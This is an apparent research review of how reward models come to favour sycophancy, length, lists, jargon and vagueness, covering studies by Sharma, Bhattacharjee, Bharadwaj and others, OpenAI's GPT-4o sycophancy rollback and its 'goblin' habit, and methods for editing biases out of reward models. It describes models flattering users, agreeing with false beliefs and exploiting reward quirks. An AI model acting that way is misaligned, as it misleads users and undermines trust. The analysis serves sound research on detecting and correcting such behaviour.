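Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then estimated how much weight α each feature had in the raters' choices:

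P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …).

This model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

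The regression is meant to separate the effect of agreement from that of truthfulness, but it can do so only as well as GPT-4 labels truthfulness. If users are usually right, responses that agree with them are more likely to be true, so the regression may attribute to agreement some of the effect of accuracy that GPT-4 missed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the same question by judging whether each claim deserved agreement. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and comparisons from Community Alignment, whose annotators were in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

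| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Sharma and colleagues found a 6-point advantage, which means winning 56% of the time, close to the HH-RLHF result here. The two papers differ less on the size of raters' preference than on whether it is a problem.

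That depends on where the preference appears. The next table gives the margin for several kinds of claim.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
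| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF fairly well but fits Chatbot Arena poorly, because the largest margin there is for invalid moral claims, which a good assistant would dispute. The smaller margins are also uncertain, since the table includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a 95% interval of more than 10 points either way.

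Who does the rating may explain the difference between datasets. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophantic labels are more common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so that dataset's large margin for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. Asking new raters to judge the Chatbot Arena pairs would test the conjecture much better.

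Independent raters can also reward sycophancy because they can't recognize it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd-workers without internet access a persuasive answer that endorsed each one alongside an answer that explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. More labels of this kind wouldn't remove the error.

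### What reward models prefer

Sharma and colleagues gave the same misconceptions to the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a detailed correction 45% of the time.

These figures don't show how often the reward model would favor sycophancy in ordinary use. The brief corrections contained no explanation, so the reward model may have scored them low for being unhelpful. The researchers had also chosen each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 under a related reward model, which is about 3.6 standard deviations above average if scores follow a bell curve. The test does show that the reward model can overrate very persuasive false answers, which matters because strong optimization selects for such answers.

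Shapira and colleagues measured the preference with ordinary samples. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's belief and 64 with an instruction to correct it, then compared the average scores. Most of the questions came from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. All three had learned from human comparisons.

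Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but agreement did so often enough for optimization to make some answers worse.

Similar percentages are only weak evidence of a shared reward bias, because the three reward models might favor agreement on different prompts. If each did so on 35% of prompts independently, all three would favor agreement on only about 4%. If they shared one bias, the overlap could be as high as 35%. Counting the prompts on which all three favor agreement would distinguish these cases without further training.

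The two instructions may also have changed more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that supportive answers may sound more encouraging or confident, and they didn't control for length. If corrections were longer, a reward model that scores longer answers higher would appear to reward honesty. Rewriting the same answer with and without the agreement would give a cleaner comparison.

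The researchers then tested whether the score gap predicts drift. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on answers from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on those where it had scored correction higher. This isn't very surprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on scripted answers carries over to answers another model writes on its own. Because the test compared groups of prompts, it doesn't show how well the gap predicts the amount of drift on a single prompt.

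They also compared one published PPO model with its starting policy and found that the PPO model was more sycophantic overall. The measured gaps don't fully explain this, since correction scored higher on most prompts. Large gaps on a minority of prompts could be the cause, but so could differences between the reward used for PPO and the reward models in the test.

### Changing the reward and keeping the policy

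Sharma and colleagues swapped rewards in best-of-n sampling, using up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They ranked the answers with the Claude 2 reward model, then ranked them again after adding a short conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The reward model's weights, base model and training data stayed the same, so the added conversation must explain any difference in the rankings.

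The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user likes it, and answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, which they tested by attributing famous poems to the wrong poet. The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the prompted one.

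But selecting answers with the ordinary reward model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy compared with not selecting at all. On those two measures, the swap shows that the reward model discouraged sycophancy less than it could have, not that it rewarded it. The swap also shows that the reward model could often distinguish sycophantic answers from truthful ones, since a short instruction changed its ranking.

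Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose as Claude 2 trained against this reward model. In an earlier run with a 52-billion-parameter reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry had no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy rose in both runs, so it is the best candidate for a shared reward bias. Both reward models learned partly from the same human comparisons, which could explain such a bias. However, the two runs also trained different policies, so we can't attribute the differences between their results to the reward models alone.

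These experiments also can't explain why mimicry fell under best-of-n but rose in training. The best-of-n answers came from a different policy than the one in the training run, and training used a broad mixture of prompts instead of the misattributed poems. Running best-of-n on Claude 2's own starting policy would show whether the reward model's ranking could account for the rise.

Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized it would have removed it during training, which didn't happen. This is reasonable evidence that the reward model didn't penalize sycophancy strongly, but the training prompts may have contained few mistaken beliefs for the policy to correct.

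Another of their experiments separates the policy's limits from the reward model's errors. They instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used different reward models to choose among them. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always preferred the truth still chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the samples was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model chose one about 75% of the time. So for about a quarter of these misconceptions, no reward model could have made best-of-n succeed, and for another half, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one. The test was severe, because a single truthful answer might have had to outscore thousands of persuasive false ones.

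### Rewards written to favor social values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger swap with full training. They started from 3,602 values that language models express in conversation, such as empathy and supportiveness, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. Some rubrics openly rewarded sycophancy, although nobody had asked for that. The one for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

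The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using a language model to grade its answers against one rubric at a time. Every run used the same starting policy, training prompts and algorithm. The table shows how often the trained models agreed inappropriately on a separate set of prompts.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
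| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value (average of 20) | 36.93% |

In all 20 pairs, emphasizing a value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it. The average gap was 2.95 points, and the largest was 5.98, for supportiveness. The gap had been 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

This is good evidence that the reward caused the difference between paired runs, but poor evidence about how often value-based rewards cause sycophancy, because the researchers selected the values for that effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The researchers used only one policy and one algorithm, and caution against using the result to estimate sycophancy in deployed systems.

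The model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 38% of the time, and emphasizing these values raised that rate by only about 2 points. Most of the sycophancy in the finished models therefore didn't depend on this emphasis. Some of it may have come from the starting policy, and some from whatever the neutral judge rewarded.

### Can a weak preference cause a large drift?

Optimization can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency, as the earlier calculation for lists showed. The small margins in human preference data therefore don't rule out the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard them as evidence against it. If the more agreeable answer wins 59% of comparisons, as in HH-RLHF excluding ties, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. The next table shows how this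 would change a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, if every agreeing answer had this advantage and training reached the optimum.

| Dataset | Score advantage | Final agreement, β = 1 | Final agreement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.35 | 26% | 90% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.36 | 26% | 90% |
| Community Alignment | 0.10 | 22% | 40% |

So a weak average preference doesn't rule out strong drift, but it doesn't make strong drift on false claims likely either, because most of these comparisons involved other kinds of claims. Sycophancy depends on how the reward model scores answers when the user is wrong, which in turn depends on how well it distinguishes those cases from ones where the user is right.

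Suppose users are right in 80% of comparisons, and raters choose the more agreeable answer in 60% of those. When users are wrong, raters choose it only 45% of the time. A reward model that can distinguish false claims from true ones learns to favor correcting the false ones, and with β = 0.1 the policy's agreement with false claims falls from 20% to about 3%. A reward model that can't distinguish them learns one average preference, in which the agreeable answer wins 57% of the time, and the policy's agreement with false claims rises from 20% to about 81%.

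In this example, a sycophantic policy could result even though the raters favored correction whenever the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly note that data full of valid claims could teach a broad link between agreement and reward. Swapping the reward model would remove this drift only if the new one could recognize the false claims.

Nobody has shown how much of this happens in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train reward models on them. Their rubric experiment produced much less drift than the maximum in the table's ideal calculation, but it used a small model and a fairly short run, and the gap was still growing. A useful experiment would be to train reward models only on pairs in which the user is right, then test whether they also favor agreement when the user is wrong.

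### Several changes at once: GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing to all users an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophantic answers.

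A change of weights alone could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 1 point below correction, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for feedback, the combined score for agreement is 0.4 below correction. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 above. For a policy that starts at 20% agreement, with β = 0.1, the optimal rate of agreement rises from less than 1% to about 65%. Neither signal's scores have changed, so examining each signal separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

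The memory change makes the cause harder to identify, because memory can affect answers without changing the model's weights. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 finished models with a short profile of the user placed just before the prompt. When the profile matched the person the prompt was written for, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A comparison of a model before and after RLHF should therefore give both versions the same information about the user.

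OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem partly because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A small trial with real users looked positive, but the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the reward. If users rate agreement highly, those ratings will improve as the model becomes more sycophantic. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it.

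Returning to the earlier version showed that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but not which part. OpenAI had found that each change looked beneficial on its own, but it had not tested for sycophancy, so those results reveal little about how each change affected it. Even if feedback, memory and fresher data had been the only changes, testing every combination would take eight versions of the model. The post reports no such comparison, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

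## Tracing a reward model's preference to its training data and on to the policy

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy combined several claims, any of which could be true without the others. Almost any statement that a reward model gave a policy a feature such as flattery, lists or padding also combines separate claims. It implies that the reward model scores answers higher because they have the feature, that the reward model learned to do this from its preference data, and that the policy changed because of those scores.

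The link from training data to reward model and the link from reward model to policy each need their own evidence. For example, a reward model might favor jargon because of its base model, regardless of which answers the raters chose. That preference might have no effect on the policy if the policy's answers to any one prompt all contain about the same amount of jargon. A policy might also learn jargon from the example answers in its fine-tuning data, even if jargon doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

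### Does the reward model respond to the feature itself?

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature can be a misleading test of whether a reward model favors that feature. Suppose the negative movie reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones. The positive reviews will then score higher on average even if the reward model ignores sentiment and only penalizes typos. Collecting more reviews of the same kind doesn't remove this bias.

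A better test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt that differ only in the feature. The average difference between their scores is the feature's counterfactual effect, described earlier. Wang and colleagues could make such pairs by deleting headers or list markers, but a feature such as sentiment can't be deleted. Researchers therefore ask a language model to rewrite each answer and change only the feature. The model changes other things too. For example, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite a typo-filled movie review so that it began with a consonant instead of a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, even though the typo fixes may explain the increase.

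The solution is to rewrite the review a second time and compare the two rewrites, ignoring the original. When GPT-4o changed the first rewrite so that it began with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of beginning with a vowel is therefore zero, which is surely right.

This double rewriting cancels any change the rewriter makes in both directions. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Second, the side effects must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

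To test the method, the researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues then measured the effect of length on several leading reward models, and the double rewrite gave much smaller effects than the comparison of averages. For example, a short, carelessly typed answer about video games scored 0.117, GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened again scored 0.147. Only about a fifth of the gain disappeared with the extra length, so the rest came from something else GPT-4o had changed, probably the careless writing. They suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly a product of naive comparisons.

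That may go too far, because the first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter that lengthens an answer adds both useful detail and padding. When it shortens the answer again, it may cut the padding but keep the detail, which would make the estimated effect of length too small.

Wang and colleagues found when forecasting drift that a policy can learn to write longer answers even if length alone has little effect on the reward, because longer answers tend to have something else that the reward model favors. Counterfactual pairs are the right way to find out what a reward model responds to, but forecasting drift also requires the policy's own answers. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the effects they measure carry over to a trained policy.

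### Explanations written by a language model

Double rewriting can only test features that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest features to test. Given two answers and which one the reward model scored higher, the model writes short descriptions of behaviors that might explain the difference. A second language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. The paper uses DPO to train the first model to favor descriptions that pass.

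Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass by chance.

The same explanations did much better on an easier test. When a judge saw an explanation and both answers, it picked the higher-scoring answer 82% to 92% of the time. So most of the explanations described a real difference between the answers, but more than half failed when the researchers changed that difference. An explanation that fits a reward model's past scores is therefore weak evidence of what caused them.

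For one of the three, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues condensed the explanations from 100 pairs of answers into 15 general preferences. Many are reasonable, such as breaking a procedure into steps, giving concrete examples and correcting false premises. Others could produce bad habits, such as friendly validation of the user, closing summaries and added statements of confidence. Some conflict, such as the preferences for direct answers without digressions and for answers that add broader context, though the reward model may favor each on different prompts. He and colleagues don't describe retesting the preferences after condensing them, so some may be plausible but inaccurate.

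A separate analysis of 50 pairs looked for biases. It kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. This left six suspected biases:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding neighboring topics
- sounding decisive
- giving precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

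With so few pairs, these are best treated as leads for further testing.

The method also compares each original answer with a single rewrite, without the correction that Reber and colleagues recommend. Requiring both edits to succeed gives some protection, because a rewriter that improved every text would make the removal test harder to pass, but it doesn't rule out side effects specific to one edit. In an example with another of the reward models, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the suggested behavior was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score by 2.7 points. But the answer had suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also supplied a clear, correct statement. Moving the same kind of statement from the beginning of a good answer to its end lowered the score by 1.3 points, which is a cleaner measure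 of the value of answering first.

### Did the preference data produce the preference?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of five preferences: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They studied four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference collection.

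The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. Following the double-rewrite method, the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but only about 13% for structure. The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% for the reward models and 21% for people. The reward models chose the more structured answer 90% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

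Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. The reported agreement rates imply that all three raters chose the same answer in only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 57% for vagueness. But the vagueness votes came from three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise, and since they had designed the test, they may have shared an idea of what a vague answer looks like.

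The vagueness pairs also differ in more than vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to touch on a wider range of topics in the vague version and to explain one topic in depth in the specific version. In the example they print, the vague answer is a series of labeled topics and the specific one is continuous prose. A reward model that favors structure or breadth would score the vague answer higher even if it had no preference for vagueness. Double rewriting can't correct this, because the difference appears in only one direction.

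Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection to see whether the training data could explain the preferences. When only one answer was structured, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances like these into strong preferences.

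The evidence supports different conclusions for structure and jargon. The reward models' preference for structure was stronger than the imbalance in the training labels, but the new raters had the same strong preference, so it is hard to call it an error. For jargon, the reward models chose the technical answer about as often as it was preferred in the training labels, and much more often than the new raters did, so the models may have learned the labels accurately. In ordinary pairs, a technical answer may also be the more expert one, and the rewritten pairs remove that advantage.

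The explanation fits vagueness worst. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new raters' choices, and those raters liked vague answers much less than the reward models did. The labels therefore don't seem to have favored vagueness. The reward models' preference for it may come from the base models, or from structure and breadth in the test pairs.

### What retraining on counterfactual data changed

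Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. Each new pair taught the reward model to prefer an answer without the feature to a worse answer with it. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

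| Feature | How often reward models chose the answer with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

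Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, barely changed. But agreement clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not favored the feature more than people did, so pushing them away from it could easily make agreement worse. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples even though both used the same test pairs.

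This experiment shows that new data can weaken a preference, but not that the old data created it. Training on hundreds of examples with jargon in the rejected response would reduce a preference for jargon whether that preference came from the original labels, the base model or the random seed.

Further training of any kind might also help. To check for this, He and colleagues fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on pairs aimed at the biases they had found and, separately, on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The targeted pairs raised its score on a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks from 70.2 to 78.7. The ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on targeting those biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no comparable control.

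A stronger test would change the original data and train again from the same base model. Singhal and colleagues came close to this when they balanced the Stack pairs by length and the correlation between score and length almost disappeared. For jargon, a researcher could remove pairs until the technical answer was the preferred one in exactly half of those left, then train one reward model on the balanced data and another on a random sample of the same size. If only the first model lost its preference for jargon, the imbalance would be the likely cause.

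### Pairs with no clear winner

Another approach is to compare reward models trained with and without a particular dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with two small public reward models from OpenAssistant. Both were trained on the same three datasets, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label features of the answers, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward score.

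Other labeled features being equal, the model trained without HH-RLHF scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the model trained with it scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence was 1.40 without HH-RLHF and 0.81 with it. HH-RLHF seems to have taught the reward model to favor harmlessness, while the preference for eloquence seems to have come from elsewhere. These estimates rely on correlations in existing answers, a weakness that counterfactual pairs are meant to fix, but they are more direct evidence of where a preference came from than a label count is.

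Training on HH-RLHF raised a reward model's agreement with the dataset's human labels from 57% to 74%. The remaining 26% of pairs include 8% that the other reward model ranked correctly. Revel and colleagues found that many disagreements involved questionable labels. Among pairs whose responses GPT-4 Turbo could tell apart, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both reward models ranked the pair correctly, but 34% when both ranked it incorrectly.

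GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of all pairs. That figure probably overstates how many pairs are ambiguous, because the labels were yes-or-no and two helpful answers counted as equal even if one was much better. Still, the researchers read pairs themselves and often couldn't distinguish the answers.

Ambiguous pairs matter because the rater still has to choose. If the choices are random, they add noise but no consistent bias. If raters break ties by picking the longer answer 60% of the time, a reward model can learn a preference for length about as strong as the average preference for agreement in HH-RLHF. Strong optimization could turn that preference into a large drift. The "easy" pairs that Singhal and colleagues suspected are therefore not the only possible source of length bias. A researcher could test this by training one reward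 model on the clear pairs and another on the ambiguous ones, then comparing their preferences with double rewrites.

### Did the reward change the policy? The goblin case

Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Revel and colleagues trained a policy, so their results can't show whether these preferences cause drift. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that started with the policy and worked backward. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

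The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it. This alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because the setting included instructions to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

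OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

This comparison doesn't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Responses with goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and rescoring the response would separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness. The comparison is still well suited to predicting drift, because for that purpose it only matters whether responses with goblins score higher, whatever the reason. The 76.2% figure reflects the direction of the preference in each dataset but not its size.

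OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of response. But another cause that affected both settings, such as creature words in the fine-tuning data, could also explain the similar increases.

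The decisive experiment would repeat the training from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged. OpenAI's account includes no such run. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but retiring it removed the instructions from users' conversations without changing the trained model. The later fix both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so any improvement could come from either change.

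GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI identified the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The increase could have come from those examples, from the reward if it was still in use, or from both.

Four runs from one starting checkpoint could separate these explanations.

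| | Unfiltered fine-tuning data | Filtered fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | Original training | Effect of filtering alone |
| Nerdy reward removed | Effect of removing the reward alone | Combined fix |

If removing the reward reduced the habit only when the data was also filtered, the examples would be enough to sustain the habit. Each run would need to be repeated with several seeds, since a rare word's frequency could easily vary from seed to seed.

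There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit. Measurements showed that the reward favored mentions of creatures, the habit was concentrated where the reward applied, and it grew during training. The evidence doesn't establish how much of that growth the reward caused, or whether removing the reward alone would have been enough. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward came to favor creatures.

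### When an artifact outlives its reward model

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry such a habit from one model to the next. A reward gives playful responses higher scores, and some of those responses mention goblins. Training makes these mentions more common, and engineers then use the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next model learns from those examples before its own reinforcement learning begins.

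Fine-tuning a new starting policy on an earlier policy's responses changes what a reward-model swap can reveal. Suppose a policy mentions goblins in 0.1% of its responses, and training with a biased reward model multiplies the odds by 10, raising the rate to about 1%. If engineers then fine-tune the next starting policy to imitate these responses, it also begins at about 1%.

Now a researcher studies the second round of training, which uses a new reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes goblins. The rate stays at 1%, so the new reward model caused no drift. That rate is still ten times what it was before the first round, because the second round started from a policy that had already learned the habit from the first reward model. The researcher might see the habit persist under the new reward model and wrongly conclude that it was always the policy's own tendency.

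Keeping the biased reward model would do more damage in the second round than in the first. Multiplying the odds by 10 again raises the rate from 1% to about 9%, an increase of 8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in the first round. The increase is larger because the policy now produces more of the responses the reward model favors, even though the reward model's preference hasn't changed.

The habit can also reach later reward models, because reward models can inherit preferences from their base models. A reward model built from a language model that has learned to write about goblins might score goblins higher. Several reward models could then share a bias that began as one model's quirk. OpenAI doesn't report this happening, but comparing reward models trained from checkpoints before and after the habit appeared would test for it.

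To trace an inherited habit, researchers therefore need to compare models across generations as well as reward models within one round. They can measure the behavior in each earlier starting policy, find where it first increased, and check which responses developers carried forward as training examples. The most direct test is to remove those examples and repeat the fine-tuning.

Examples of a habit are easiest to remove when the habit has a distinctive vocabulary. Even then, OpenAI had to search for raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins and gremlins, and it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Sycophancy has no distinctive vocabulary, and an answer that wrongly agrees with a user can look like any other polite answer. In that case it may be safer to return to a checkpoint from before the biased reward was first used, though this also discards any useful training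 done since.

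## Editing a bias out of the reward model, and why the test can mislead

Replacing a whole reward model changes many preferences at once, so if a behavior then disappears, the researcher can't tell which preference had sustained it. A more targeted experiment removes one preference, such as a preference for long answers, and leaves the rest of the reward model alone. The researcher then trains one copy of the starting policy with the original reward model and another with the edited one, and compares the results. Balancing the preference data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, has the same aim but requires training a new reward model.

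An edit to the reward model may remove too little or too much, or it may push the policy toward a different unwanted behavior. Many published tests can miss all of these problems because they check only how the edited reward model scores a fixed set of answers.

### Subtracting a feature from the score

The simplest edit works on the scores. To remove a preference for length, a researcher collects many answers and measures their length along with other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the reward model's scores from these features. The weight on length is the change in score that goes with extra length when the other measured features stay the same. The last step subtracts that part:

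edited score = original score − (weight on length) × (length).

Suppose the weight is 0.5 points per 100 tokens. A 300-token answer that scored 4.0 now scores 2.5, and a 100-token answer that scored 3.2 now scores 2.7, so the edit reverses their order.

Lamparth and colleagues show that repeating the regression on the same answers after the edit gives a weight of exactly zero on length and leaves the other weights unchanged. Because every such edit passes this check, passing it is no evidence that the edit will work in training.

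As with Singhal and colleagues' length groups, the effect of length includes the effects of unmeasured qualities that accompany it, such as useful detail, so subtracting it also removes some of the reward for those qualities.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* edits the reward model's internal representation instead. Just before the last layer computes a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the vector h. The researchers took correct solutions to math problems, each in a concise and a padded version. They averaged h over the padded versions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding. The dot product p·h measures how far an answer lies along that direction, and the edit removes that component:

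edited h = h − (p·h) p.

The last layer is usually linear, so the score is w·h plus a constant, where w is the layer's weight vector. The edit therefore lowers the score by (w·p)(p·h). This is the same subtraction as before, with p·h in place of a token count and w·p as the weight. If w·p is 0.5, an answer with p·h = 4 loses 2 points and one with p·h = 1 loses 0.5 points.

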